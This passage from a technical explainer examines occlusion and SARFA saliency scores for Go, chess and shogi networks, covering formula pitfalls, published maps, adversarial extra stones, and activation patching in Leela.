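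$$P_{\text{rem}}(s, a) = \frac{e^{Q(s, a)}}{\sum_{a' \neq \hat{a}} e^{Q(s, a')}} \quad \text{for } a \neq \hat{a} \qquad (2)$$

It then takes the KL divergence from the altered version of this distribution to the original, $D_{KL}(P_{\text{rem}}(s', \cdot) \,\|\, P_{\text{rem}}(s, \cdot))$, and converts it into a measure of similarity:

$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}} \qquad (3)$$

$K$ is 1 if the balance among the other moves stays the same, and it approaches 0 as that balance changes. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts:

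$$S = \frac{2 K \Delta p}{K + \Delta p} \qquad (4)$$

A harmonic mean is low whenever either of its parts is low. Puri and colleagues also tried the ordinary average, the geometric mean and the minimum, but the harmonic mean agreed best with the pieces that chess experts had marked.

In the invented example, removing X leaves $\Delta p$ at zero, so $S$ is zero. Removing Z leaves the balance between B and C unchanged, so $K$ is 1 and $S$ is 0.62. Removing Y raises B's share of the remaining probability from 73% to 95%. That gives a divergence of 0.17, a $K$ of 0.85 and an $S$ of 0.55.

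| Score | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in A's probability | 0 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Fall in A's log-odds | 0 | 1.74 | 2.00 |
| Total variation | 0 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| KL divergence, original to altered | 0 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| KL divergence, altered to original | 0 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Greydanus and colleagues, policy, logits | 3.38 | 2 | 2 |
| Greydanus and colleagues, policy, probabilities | 0 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
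| Greydanus and colleagues, value | 1.13 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Iyer and colleagues | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |
| SARFA | 0 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

SARFA handles X as intended but barely separates Y from Z, even though Y has exactly the effect that the relevance term should discount. This is because B was already the leading alternative, with 73% of the remaining probability, so its share had little room to grow. However good B became, the divergence could never exceed 0.31 and $K$ could never fall below 0.76, while $\Delta p$ would keep growing and $S$ would climb towards 0.71. Y therefore scores higher the more the removal improves B, which is the opposite of what the relevance term is supposed to achieve.

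The term works better when an unlikely move becomes strong. If removing Y raised C from 0 to 3 and left B at 1, $K$ would drop to 0.55 and $S$ to 0.48. With only two legal moves, the term has no effect, because the one remaining move always has all the remaining probability and $K$ is always 1. Puri and colleagues report that their map leaves the c6 pawn unmarked, but the formula doesn't guarantee this for every piece that acts the same way.

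There is also a case for marking such a piece. The c6 pawn lowers the value of the bishop's move to b4, which is partly why Stockfish preferred b6 to b4. Leaving the pawn out makes sense if the reader wants the map to show only what makes the move to b6 work, but a map that marks it could still be faithful.

The units of the Q-values matter too, because the softmax turns differences between Q-values into ratios between probabilities. If the same evaluations were written in a unit ten times larger, as 0.2, 0.1 and 0, Y would score 0.05 and Z 0.09. In a unit ten times smaller, both would score almost exactly 1. AlphaZero's values run only from −1 to +1, so with thirty legal moves, equation 1 would give a certain win a probability of only 20% even if every other move certainly lost. Using a policy network's logits instead of Q-values avoids this problem, because the network's own softmax fixes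 their scale.

Huber and colleagues' appendix gives a different formula for SARFA, which omits equation 3 and sets $K$ equal to the KL divergence. In the invented example, that version would score Y at 0.24 and Z at 0, reversing the intended order. If their code followed the printed formula, their results for SARFA come from a different score.

### When removing a piece makes the move more likely

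Removing a piece can raise the chosen move's probability, as with the g2 pawn, whose $\Delta p$ for the mating move is −0.629. The change in log-odds and Iyer and colleagues' score also show the direction of the change by their sign. Total variation, KL divergence and squared differences are never negative, so they would give the pawn a high score without showing whether its presence raised or lowered the mating move's probability.

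SARFA has a more serious problem, because a harmonic mean only makes sense for positive numbers. Puri and colleagues define their score as lying between 0 and 1 and give no rule for a negative $\Delta p$. Suppose $\Delta p$ is −0.5. Equation 4 then gives these results:

| $K$ | $S$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | −2 |
| 0.6 | −6 |
| 0.5 | undefined |
| 0.4 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 |

When the rise in probability is comparable to $K$, a small difference in $K$ turns a large negative score into a large positive one. The score is a small negative number and does little harm if $\Delta p$ is only slightly below zero and $K$ is near 1.

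The g2 pawn appears to be such a case. The logits that Lin and colleagues report suggest a $K$ of about 0.4 or less, if moves that became legal or illegal had little effect. At $K = 0.4$, equation 4 gives the pawn a score of +2.2. A reader would conclude that the pawn was the strongest support for the mate, when it actually counted against the mate.

One remedy for a negative $\Delta p$ is to set the score to zero. This keeps the map within its intended range but removes from it every piece that counted against the move. Another is to calculate the harmonic mean with the absolute value of $\Delta p$ and then restore the minus sign, which would give the g2 pawn about −0.49. Printing $\Delta p$ and $K$ on separate maps avoids the problem and shows which of the two produced a low score.

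### When the legal moves change

In the mating position, removing Black's knight from g7 makes the network's top move, pawn takes g7, illegal. The softmax then divides that move's 35.8% probability among the remaining moves. The mating move's probability would rise from 28.8% to about 45% even if no logit changed.

Puri and colleagues' restriction to moves that are legal in both positions removes this effect. It has to apply to both distributions:

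$$p_{\text{both}}(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_{b \in L(s) \cap L(s')} e^{z_b}}$$

The mate then starts at about 45% in the original position as well, and any further change comes from the logits. But each piece now has its own starting point. On the same map, the knight's score would measure a change from 45%, while the score of a piece whose removal affects no legal moves would measure a change from 28.8%. Log-odds have the same problem because they also depend on which other moves are included. The difference between two moves' logits avoids this problem, as long as both moves remain legal.

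Removing a piece can also add moves. In Go, the point where the stone stood usually becomes playable, and the network may give a high probability to playing there. If probabilities are computed over all legal moves, this could sharply lower the chosen move's probability even if its standing among the original candidates hadn't changed. The restricted comparison ignores the new move, which suits the question of why the network preferred one available move to another. But it can't show that a piece was preventing a stronger move, as when a player's own pawn blocks a rook from giving mate in chess.

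KL divergence needs the restriction because it can otherwise become infinite. If a move with nonzero probability disappears, the formula for the divergence from the original distribution to the altered one divides by zero, and the same happens in the reverse divergence if a new move appears. Total variation stays finite, but it counts the lost move's probability as part of the change, so removing the knight on g7 would score at least 0.358 whatever happened to the logits.

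Restricted scores are easier to judge when the analyst reports how much of the original probability they leave out. For the knight, this is at least 35.8%, so a reader can see that the score describes only part of the network's decision.

### Matching the score to the question

| Question | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| How far does this piece support the move against all others? | Fall in log-odds, or in probability |
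| Why this move and not a particular alternative? | Change in the difference between their two logits |
| What shapes the whole distribution? | Total variation, or KL divergence with its direction stated |
| What affects the result expected after this move? | Difference in the move's Q-value |
| What affects the position's value? | Difference in value, with its sign |

SARFA suits the narrower task of finding pieces that support the chosen move without much affecting the relative probabilities of the other moves. For an ordinary policy network, the fall in the chosen move's log-odds is a better starting point. Its sign shows whether occlusion made the move less or more likely, it ignores shifts common to all logits, and it still registers changes when one move has nearly all the probability. But it can't be split cleanly into a change in the move's own logit and a change in the strength of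 its rivals, because a shift common to all logits changes both.

Huber and colleagues' experiments support choosing a score that fits the question being asked. They hid the whole Atari screen, then uncovered the pixels that each saliency map ranked highest and measured how quickly the agent's original output returned. One test used the chosen action's Q-value, which largely reflects how good the situation is. Another used its advantage, which is how much better the action is than the situation's overall value. In Pac-Man, with black as the covering colour, plain occlusion scored 3.08 on the Q-value test and SARFA scored 0.83. On the advantage test, SARFA led by 1.7 to 1.23, and it came first in three of the four games.

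These results depended heavily on the covering. Both methods did poorly when the test hid pixels with random values instead of black. Changing the covering used to make the maps improved their results there but ruined them on the black tests. The maps themselves showed a clearer difference between methods. All the other methods regularly highlighted the game's score display, which is a good guide to how well the agent is doing but little help in choosing which way to move next. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues inspected highlighted it.

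## What have such maps shown in Go, chess and shogi?

Researchers have published attribution maps for Go, chess and shogi. Some explain a policy network, and others explain a value output or an engine that searches. A few are computed from gradients, with occlusion used only as a check.

### Go

Pang and Ito introduced their occlusion of the Go board in 2018. Nobody had a clear account of why deep learning worked so well in Go, so they borrowed visualization techniques from image recognition to study a policy network. Some of these techniques show what the intermediate layers do, and Pang and Ito used them to follow the network through its training. They present occlusion as a way to find the parts of the board that are important for predicting the next move. In the 2021 journal version, they added maps made with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method.

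Occlusion could also help analysts follow a network's training. They could map the same position at several stages, using the same replacement each time, to see when a particular stone starts to affect the predicted move.

Puri and colleagues give an example from MiniGo, an open-source program built on DeepMind's published methods, using a position from a collection of Go puzzles. In the top left corner, four white stones threaten a row of three black ones. Three of the white stones form a row directly below the black row, and the fourth is below them, which makes them harder to capture. MiniGo, playing Black, puts a stone below the fourth white stone, which starts to surround all four. The SARFA map highlights the four white stones and the black stones already around them.

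Other scores gave very different maps of the same position. The score of Greydanus and colleagues highlights almost every stone on the board, while that of Iyer and colleagues highlights only a few. Puri and colleagues call the SARFA map correct because it fits their reading of the fight, but that doesn't show that it is more faithful to the network. If MiniGo's whole move distribution did depend on most of the stones, the map with almost every stone highlighted would be a good answer to the broader question of which stones affect that distribution.

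Mandai and Kaneko tested far more positions. Their maps are based on gradients, and they removed stones only to check how well the maps had ranked them. They trained a network for 9 by 9 Go on two million self-play games by the program Aya, using one position from each game. They scored each point on the board by adding up the absolute gradients there across all input planes.

For the check, they took 9,947 positions from 100 games that they had not used in training. In each position they removed the stone at the highest-ranked point and measured how much the output changed. They repeated this with a random stone and with the lowest-ranked one. Their measure for the policy was cross-entropy:

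$$H(p, p') = -\sum_b p(b \mid s) \ln p(b \mid s')$$

This equals the KL divergence from the original distribution to the altered one, plus a term that depends only on the original distribution. The sum is therefore above zero even when a removal changes nothing, unless the network was certain of its move. The extra term is the same for all three removals from a given position, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them, though it can affect comparisons between the opening and the endgame.

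From the middle of the game on, removing the highest-ranked stone changed the policy more than removing a random one. In the opening, removing any stone changed the prediction greatly. Few games lasted beyond 100 moves, so the results after move 100 are unstable.

The value output behaved differently in the opening, where removing a random or low-ranked stone changed it a lot and removing the highest-ranked stone hardly changed it. Mandai and Kaneko suggest that random removals produced positions unlike any in the training data, and that the network's value estimates for them varied widely. Their procedure may also explain part of the gap, since they removed nothing when the highest-ranked point was empty, which left the value unchanged. Later in the game, removing the highest-ranked stones had the larger effect, as expected.

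Mandai and Kaneko also worked out a map for the value after tree search. In their simplified version of the search, this value is the average of the network's values for every position in the search tree $T$:

$$\hat{v}(s_0) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{s \in T} v(s)$$

A move that captures nothing only adds a stone to the planes and switches the side to move. The gradient for the searched value is therefore the average of the value gradients at all the positions in the tree, with the sign reversed for the side-to-move plane where the turn has changed. The calculation doesn't hold when stones are captured, but Mandai and Kaneko used it for positions with captures too. They tested the search maps on 1,000 positions, each from a different game, by adding noise at one point. Noise at the highest-ranked point changed the searched value more than noise at a random point, and the effect grew with the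 amount of noise.

They print the policy, value and search maps for one position side by side, but they don't measure how much the three differ in general. A search map can differ from a value map because its average includes gradients from positions several moves ahead, so it can mark a stone that only becomes important later in the fight.

The three outputs also differ greatly in playing strength, and for this network a policy map explains the weakest one. Against Pachi, another Go program, the network won 13.4% of games when it chose moves by policy alone, 62.9% when it chose by value after looking one move ahead, and 91.0% when it used tree search.

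### Chess

Puri and colleagues' best-known maps explain moves by Stockfish 10, which scores positions with heuristics and chooses moves by alpha–beta search rather than with a policy network. Alpha–beta search looks ahead through moves and replies, skipping lines that can't affect the choice.

In one position, Stockfish sacrifices its queen by capturing on h7. Black's king has to recapture, and a white rook then gives mate on h5 while a white bishop guards g6, the king's escape square. The SARFA map highlights the rook and the bishop, the two pieces needed to finish the attack. It also highlights the queen, but that mark is hard to interpret because SARFA's formula can't score the piece that makes the move.

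In another example, with Black to move, White's queen on d2 is overloaded, meaning it has two jobs it can't do at once. It guards g2, where Black's queen and bishop threaten mate, and it is the only protection for White's rook on a5. Stockfish sacrifices a rook on d4. If White's pawn on c3 recaptures, Black's other bishop can go to b4 and attack the queen and the a5 rook together. Puri and colleagues say the map highlights several of these features.

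A third map highlights White's pawn on e4 in a position that leads to a pin. White's rook captures on d6, Black's rook recaptures, and White's bishop then pins that rook to the king. The e4 pawn can then attack the pinned rook as well.

All three explanations depend on moves that haven't happened yet. Stockfish can find the mate on h5 by searching, and without the rook its search would show that White has lost a queen for nothing. The rook should be prominent on a map for any engine that searches this line accurately. A policy network might choose the same capture because of the rook and the bishop, or because the position resembles others in which such a sacrifice worked. The Stockfish map can't show which reason applies to the network. Maps of the two kinds of system can also differ sharply. In Lin and colleagues' mating position, the g2 pawn strongly affected the network's prediction,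 but a map of Stockfish's move should leave the pawn almost blank.

Puri and colleagues also mapped the three best moves in a single chess position. One of them, queen to d4, protects a pawn on g7, and only the map for that move highlights the pawn. A reader who saw only one map could not tell whether an unmarked piece was unimportant in the position or just unimportant to that move.

In an appendix, they apply SARFA to chess moves by a neural-network program they call LeelaZero. Their link leads to a Go program of that name, so they presumably used its chess counterpart, Leela Chess Zero. They again report that the older scores highlight several pieces unrelated to the move, while SARFA highlights the relevant ones. This comes closer to explaining a network, but they don't specify whether the Q-values came from the network alone or from the program's search.

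### Shogi

Shogi has a 9 by 9 board, and players can put captured pieces back on it as their own. A square's name gives its file and then its row, so 3-9 is on the third file from the right and the ninth row from the top, seen from Black's side.

In *Application of Saliency Extraction Methods to Neural Networks in Shogi*, Nakayashiki and Kaneko (2018) applied methods from image classification to a shogi network and compared several ways of drawing the results. In *Improving Interpretability of Shogi AI's Moves Based on Feature Attribution*, Hirose, Waga and Suenaga (2023) describe these methods as gradient-based. They object that a heat map can show that a piece or square matters without showing why, which makes it hard for beginners to use. They instead score statements about the position, such as "2-8 is empty" or "Black does not attack 3-9".

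They change the board in four ways: removing a piece, placing a captured piece, swapping the contents of two squares, or shuffling several squares at random. They keep only altered positions that pass a set of legality checks, and calculate a SARFA score for each. A statement's score is then

$$S(f) = \text{mean of } S \text{ where } f \text{ changed} \; - \; \text{mean of } S \text{ where } f \text{ stayed the same}$$

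For a negative $\Delta p$, they use its absolute value and restore the sign afterwards, the remedy described in the previous section.

One example from Hirose and colleagues is a forced mate. White moves a horse, which is a promoted bishop, to 3-9 and checks the king on 1-7 along the diagonal through 2-8. The king retreats to 1-8, and the horse mates on 2-8, where a white silver on 3-7 protects it. They tested the evaluation function of the engine Suisho 5 on this position by comparing its evaluations before and after the move, so the scores don't involve Suisho's search. They also show results from their earlier method, which reverses individual inputs to dlshogi, a shogi program with a neural network and Monte Carlo tree search.

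| Statement about the position | Suisho 5, altered boards | dlshogi, reversed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Black does not attack 3-9 | 0.675 | 0.602 |
| 2-8 is empty | 0.584 | 0.543 |
| White has a silver on 3-7 | 0.444 | 0.273 |

All three statements make sense in the game. Black can't capture the horse on 3-9, the empty square lets the horse give check, and the silver protects it when it gives mate. The first two statements are about things that are absent, which a map made only by removing pieces can't score. Both systems and both methods rank the statements in the same order here, but this is a single position with an obvious tactic.

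A second mate shows a weakness of the newer method. White plays a gold to 9-8, with a dragon (a promoted rook) on 5-8. For both Suisho and dlshogi, most of the highest-ranked statements concern squares that the dragon attacks. These include 6-8, 7-8 and 8-8, which lead towards the gold, but also 4-8, 5-7 and 5-9, which lie in other directions and probably contribute little to the mate. Moving or removing the dragon changes all these attacks together, so the method can't separate the useful ones from the rest.

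Hirose and colleagues then compared their two methods on dlshogi, using 500 random positions from 135 professional games. They started with an input of all zeros and put back the original inputs in order of rank, recording the chosen move's probability after each step. A method scores well if its highest-ranked inputs quickly restore the probability. The newer method averaged 0.256 and the older one 0.663.

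They attribute the gap mainly to inputs that always change together. For example, removing a pawn from 2-8 also removes its attack on 2-7. If dlshogi relies only on the attack, the newer method still gives credit to both. The older method can reverse each input separately, though this creates inputs that no real board could produce. The test also restores inputs one at a time, which suits the older method. The older method's higher score is good evidence about which of dlshogi's inputs matter, but weaker evidence about which pieces do.

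Ota and Nakazawa (2024), in *Visualization Methods for the Decision-Making Basis of Shogi AI Moves*, map which pieces' attacks are important to dlshogi's policy and value. They also extend the method to the value after tree search, as Mandai and Kaneko did in Go. They found that the attack their method ranks highest has a large effect on both the policy and the value. This supports the method's choice of top attack, but the rest of the ranking could still be wrong.

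### How far the patterns go

The illustrated maps for all three games mark attackers and defenders. The marked pieces include the white group under attack in the corner of the MiniGo board, the bishop guarding g6 in chess and the silver protecting 2-8 in shogi. The chess and shogi examples also involve empty squares, such as the escape square on g6 and the open diagonal through 2-8.

This pattern is less surprising given the choice of examples. Puri and colleagues took their chess and Go examples from puzzles, and both positions illustrated by Hirose and colleagues are forced mates. A mate usually fails if a piece guarding an escape square is removed, so any system that evaluates the mate correctly has to respond to its removal. Quiet positions, where several moves are about equally good, may produce much less tidy maps.

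There is less evidence that networks rely mostly on nearby stones. The SARFA map for MiniGo fits that idea, since all the highlighted stones are in or around one fight, but it covers only one position. Mandai and Kaneko, and Hirose and colleagues, used samples large enough to look for such a pattern, but they measured how well the rankings predicted changes in the output, not how far the top-ranked points were from the move. To test this, an analyst could take many positions from ordinary games, remove each stone in turn and plot the change in the predicted move's log-odds against the stone's distance from that move.

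Distant pieces matter in some examples. In the overloaded-queen position, the threatened rook on a5 is on the opposite side of the board from the mate threat on g2, but that map explains Stockfish's search, not a policy network's output. In Lin and colleagues' position, the g2 pawn is five ranks from the mating square, and the evidence comes directly from a policy network. The dragon on 5-8, four files from where the gold lands, may be another case.

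In dlshogi, though, the input includes marks for the squares that each side attacks, so the distant dragon's influence also appears as a mark on 8-8, right beside the gold. As with KataGo's ladder planes, program code computes these marks before the network runs, so neither reversing the mark on 8-8 nor removing the dragon would show that the network had learned to trace the dragon's line across the board.

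## Does removing a piece test the network or change the game?

Removing a piece gives the network a different position to evaluate, and its move probabilities may change for three reasons. The network may have used the piece to choose its original move. The best move may be different in the new position. Or the new position may be off-distribution, meaning unlike the positions in the network's training games, so the network is extrapolating and its output may reveal little about how it handles normal positions.

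A network probably uses a bishop that protects a queen giving mate. In Puri and colleagues' Stockfish example, removing Black's c6 pawn changes the game itself, because a different bishop move becomes best. Mandai and Kaneko's Go network gave erratic values after they removed stones in the opening, and they suggested extrapolation as the cause.

These causes can also act together. If a network plays a move because an enemy knight is pinned, it has used the pin, but removing the knight also changes which move is best. An occlusion score is a single number, so it shows that the output depends on the piece but not why. Hammersborg and Strümke considered such methods unsuitable for chess, because adding or removing one piece is likely to alter a position so much that the piece's own contribution is hard to isolate.

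### The pawn on g2

The mating position from Lin and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell these causes apart. With White's g2 pawn on the board, the network BT4 rated queen takes h7, which is mate, close to pawn takes g7 and queen takes d7. Removing the pawn made the mate its clear choice. BT4 rarely misses a mate in one, having solved 99.6% of 20,000 such puzzles without search.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gives too much weight to defence. In their account, the pawn makes White's queen and king look secure, and this steers the network towards cautious moves and away from an immediate win. They call this "defensive fixation". Their evidence comes from internal features that respond to recognisable things on the board. When they switched off the feature that detects the g2 pawn, a feature on h3 linked to queen exchanges weakened by 37%. That feature tends to be stronger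 when the queen is protected, but the correlation is moderate (0.52). Another feature, which responds to possible checks by Black's rook or queen, disappeared from g2 and appeared on g7.

A rival explanation is that the other moves really are worse without the pawn. A white pawn on g2 protects the queen on h3. The queen-exchange feature and the move queen takes d7 suggest that Black's queen is on d7, attacking White's queen along the diagonal. Lin and colleagues describe g2 as the square in front of White's king, so the pawn appears to shield the king from a rook on the g-file.

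If the g2 pawn is removed and White plays pawn takes g7, Black's rook can recapture, giving check if the rest of the file is empty. White then has to answer the check while the queen on h3 is under attack and unprotected. The capture on g7 may have become a bad move, and a slow move elsewhere would lose the queen. A network that evaluated all this correctly would put more probability on the mate without overrating defence.

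Neither explanation fits queen takes d7 very well. The move's logit fell by 3.4 when the pawn was removed, even though trading queens would save White's queen from capture. Lin and colleagues argue that the network is more likely to move the queen when it is unprotected, but this queen move became much less likely.

A strong engine could help settle this by evaluating pawn takes g7 and queen takes d7 with and without the g2 pawn. If both moves win comfortably on both boards, the large drop in their logits is out of proportion, which would support the idea that the network misjudges defence. If they go from winning to losing when the pawn is removed, a good player would also rate them much lower. The network would still have made a mistake in the original position, because the mate wins at once on both boards.

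### Switching off the pawn feature

In their second test, Lin and colleagues left the pawn on the board. The pawn-detecting feature is in the first of the network's 15 layers, and in their checks it responded to all the mover's pawns and nothing else. They subtracted its contribution at g2 from the network's internal values and ran the later layers as usual. The table gives each move's logit and probability.

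| Move | Original | Pawn removed | Feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7 (mate) | 2.04, 28.8% | 3.59, 91.7% | 3.53, 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 2.26, 35.8% | −2.29, 0.26% | −0.79, 1.20% |
| Queen takes d7 | 1.95, 26.1% | −1.42, 0.61% | −2.24, 0.28% |

Switching off the feature leaves the input planes and the list of legal moves unchanged. Given the close agreement, the jump to 90.6% therefore can't come from a leftover copy of the pawn in the history planes or from a change in which moves are legal.

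But this test can't show whether the network overrates defence. In both tests, the later layers receive much the same information, that no white pawn stands on g2, so they evaluate a position with an unprotected queen and an open file in front of the king. If the other moves really are worse in that position, a competent network will rate them lower, however the pawn was removed. The test doesn't fully rule out extrapolation either, because internal values that lack the pawn's feature don't normally occur when the pawn is in the input.

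More specific tests had much smaller effects than removing the pawn. When Lin and colleagues subtracted twice the contribution of the queen-exchange feature, the probability of the mate rose by 3.6 percentage points and that of queen takes d7 by 2.0. Removing the pawn had raised the probability of the mate far more and lowered that of queen takes d7, so subtracting the feature accounts for little of the first change and has the opposite effect on the second. Copying the rook-threat feature's original value from g2 to g7 lowered the probability of pawn takes g7 from 35.8% to 32.6%, whereas removing the pawn lowered it almost to zero. The links tested explain only a small part of the pawn's effect, although Lin and colleagues present these results as a causal chain.

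Small effects from single features don't refute their account, because the network can spread one function over several layers. For example, three features carry the information that the bishop on d3 controls h7. Cutting their connection from d3 to h7 lowered the mate only from 28.8% to 23.4%, but subtracting twice their contributions lowered it to 0.7%.

The bishop test is also more specific than taking the bishop off the board, because it cuts only the bishop's link to h7 and leaves its other functions in place. A similar test for the g2 pawn could cut only its protection of the queen or only its shielding of the king. That would show which function affects the network's choice, though an engine would still be needed to check whether the network gives it too much weight.

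### What it means for a piece to be absent

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey methods that divide a single prediction among its inputs. They argue that all of these methods rely on assumptions and trace common failures to five choices: what counts as an absent input, what to compare the input with, which path to follow between the two, which alterations count as nearby, and what quantity to pass back through the network. They list occlusion under the choice of alterations and include off-distribution alterations among the failures.

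They give three standard meanings of absence. For a single square $i$, with $x_{-i}$ for the rest of the board, these become:

$$f(x_{-i}, x'_i) \qquad \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[f(x_{-i}, x'_i)\right] \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_{-i} = x_{-i}\right]$$

The single-reference version on the left replaces the square's contents with one fixed value $x'_i$, such as empty. The marginal version in the middle averages over many replacements, drawn without regard to the rest of the board. The conditional version on the right averages over realistic positions that match the original on every other square.

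These versions can give the g2 pawn very different scores. For the marginal version, suppose g2 holds a white pawn in 70% of the reference positions and is empty in the rest. These percentages are invented, but the network's outputs for both cases are known.

| Meaning of absence | Mate's average probability | Score of the g2 pawn |
|---|---|---|
| Single reference: g2 is empty | 91.7% | −62.9 points |
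| Marginal: pawn 70%, empty 30% | 47.7% | −18.9 points |
| Conditional: matches the other 63 squares | about 28.8% | about 0 |

The conditional score is close to zero because a chess database is unlikely to contain any position that differs from this one only on g2. If the original is the only match, the average is the original output. The conditional version avoids unrealistic boards, but it assigns no importance to a piece whose presence can be inferred from the rest of the position. Sarpong and Commey note that the marginal and conditional versions agree only when the inputs are independent, and the pieces on a chessboard are far from independent.

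They also distinguish attribution from a feature's causal effect, and warn that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference. Occlusion intervenes on the network's input, so its score does measure a causal effect on the output.

### Extra stones that change nothing

A cleaner test of the network would change the board without changing the game. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* reports such a test on four strong Go programs. The researchers added one or two meaningless stones to positions from real games, mostly by professionals and AI programs. They counted a stone as meaningless if it changed the winning chances by no more than 10 percentage points, as judged by KataGo with 800 search steps, which is much stronger than the networks on their own. The original best move also had to remain good.

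In more than nine games out of ten, the researchers found at least one position where adding stones that should not matter led a network without search to a move that lowered its winning chances by at least 50 percentage points. Search helped, but KataGo with 50 search steps still made such mistakes in about two thirds of a smaller set of games. Three amateur players reviewed 100 of the altered positions and quickly confirmed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. For networks without search, they also agreed every time that the new move turned a win into a loss.

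A game counted toward these rates if the network failed on just one of its altered positions, and each game had about 600,000 of them on average. The experiment therefore shows that failures exist in most games, not that most extra stones mislead a network. An occlusion map tests only a few hundred changes, and they aren't chosen to mislead the network.

When only one stone was added, reversing the experiment gives an ordinary occlusion test. The test starts with the meaningless stone on the board, and removing it changes the network's choice from a blunder to a good move. An occlusion map would give this stone a high score, which would be faithful to the network's behavior even though the stone doesn't matter to the fight.

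The researchers found that the networks often failed because they relied too much on the last move played. An added stone enters the history planes as a recent move, so part of its effect may come from the move history rather than its position on the board. When they averaged KataGo's policy over two orders of the same moves, the share of games with a one-stone failure fell from 84% to 58%. Deleting a recently played stone for an occlusion map also changes the move history, so the stone's score may be unusually high.

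The same kind of engine check can help to interpret an occlusion score. The analyst runs a strong engine on the board before and after the removal and compares its verdicts with the network's output:

| Engine after the removal | Network after the removal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same best move, similar values | Changes a lot | A learned habit or extrapolation |
| Different best move | Makes the same switch | The game changed and the network responded correctly |
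| Different best move | Hardly changes | The network doesn't take the piece's role into account |
| Same best move, other moves much worse | Favours the best move more | The game changed for the other moves |

The g2 pawn would fall in the last row if the rival explanation is right, and in the first row if the other moves are still as good as before. The check needs an engine search on each altered board, but the analyst can limit it to pieces with high scores. The engine may also share the network's blind spots. To reduce this risk, the Go researchers made KataGo also evaluate the original best move on the altered board, so it couldn't overlook that move.

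### Making smaller changes

Changing less of the position also limits the problem. Moving a piece by one square keeps the number of pieces the same and may affect only one of that piece's functions. In the mating position, a pawn moved from g2 to g3 would still be in front of the king but would no longer protect the queen on h3. If the mate's probability jumped as it did when the pawn was removed, the more likely reason would be that the queen had lost its protection.

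A white bishop in place of the pawn on g2 would also protect h3 and block the file. If the network still divided its probability among the three moves, it would be responding to what the piece does and not to the presence of a pawn. But White already has a bishop on d3, which is a light square like g2. A player can have two bishops on the same colour of square only after a promotion, so the network has probably seen very few such positions and is more likely to be extrapolating, even though the replacement keeps the game similar.

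Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, automated the choice of small changes. They generated many random ones, each affecting a single square or the location of a single piece, and kept those that strongly changed the preferred move of a Leela network but hardly affected a smaller, weaker version of it. This selects for subtle details, because a crude change, such as removing a queen, would probably affect both networks and be discarded.

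Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, describes the aim as making the original best move no longer best while leaving most of the position intact. This deliberately changes the game. The analyst knows the right answer is different and studies how the network arrives at it.

Such changes reveal the details that decide between two moves, but they don't produce a score for every piece on the board. To avoid contradictions with the history planes, both studies also used a version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues had retrained to use only the current position. Cruz reports that it plays equally well, but strictly speaking the results describe the retrained version, not the original.

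### Activation patching between paired positions

A pair of positions also makes activation patching possible. This technique replaces values inside a network with values from another run to test what those values cause. For chess, it works as follows:

1. Run the network on the altered position and store its internal values.
2. Run it on the original position, but at one square in one layer, insert the stored values.
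3. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. Measure how far the log-odds of the correct move fall.

The input and the legal moves stay the same as in the original position. Inserting the stored values for every square at once would reproduce the altered position's result, apart from the list of legal moves. Inserting them one square at a time shows where in the network the difference between the two boards matters.

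Jenner and colleagues applied this to 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and the weaker network didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook mates on h4. The altered board differs from the original only on h6. In the early layers, patching h6 had the largest effect, as expected. In the middle layers the most important square was h4, where the rook will mate two moves later, and in the late layers it was g6, where the knight is about to land.

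The same pattern held on average. In the tenth layer, patching the destination of the third move in the solution, counting both players' moves, lowered the correct move's log-odds by 1.88, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Among squares with no special role, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. A general disturbance from mixing two boards should affect many squares, so this difference is good evidence that the network used information about the future move. A map made by removing pieces could not have shown the effect at h4, because that square is empty when the puzzle begins.

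A still smaller intervention supports the same conclusion. In a transformer, attention controls how much information one square receives from another. Jenner and colleagues zeroed the single attention value that carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination in one part of the twelfth layer. This lowered the correct move's log-odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 values in the same part all at once had a much smaller effect.

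The choice of puzzles limits how far these results apply. In 83% of them, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in puzzles without this pattern. Cruz extended the tests to longer solutions and also found that the results depended strongly on the type of puzzle. The destination of the fifth move had a marked effect in some types and hardly any in others.

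A small effect doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the information being tested. In Cruz's tests, patching the squares of the opponent's replies had little direct effect, even though simple classifiers could partly predict those replies from the network's internal values. The network may not use this information, or patching may miss its effect because it passes through several components at once.

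Jenner and colleagues excluded the puzzles Leela failed, since there is little reason to expect the network to represent a solution it didn't choose. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests on their "forgotten" puzzles, where the correct move ranks first in a middle layer but not in the final output. They tested whether look-ahead had failed or been overridden, and concluded that learned priors override it. A similar cause might explain the missed mate in Lin and colleagues' position, as a third possibility besides overrated defence and worse alternatives.

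Ladders provide natural pairs of positions in Go, since the same ladder can appear with and without a ladder breaker. A 2023 experiment used 50 such pairs to study Leela Zero, an open-source network built to AlphaGo Zero's design. The network's probability for the move that continues the ladder, averaged on a logarithmic scale, was 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. Each layer has 256 channels, which are board-sized grids of internal values. Copying one channel's values in the first five layers from the board with the breaker to the board without it reproduced about 80% of the difference. The next most important channel reproduced 16%.

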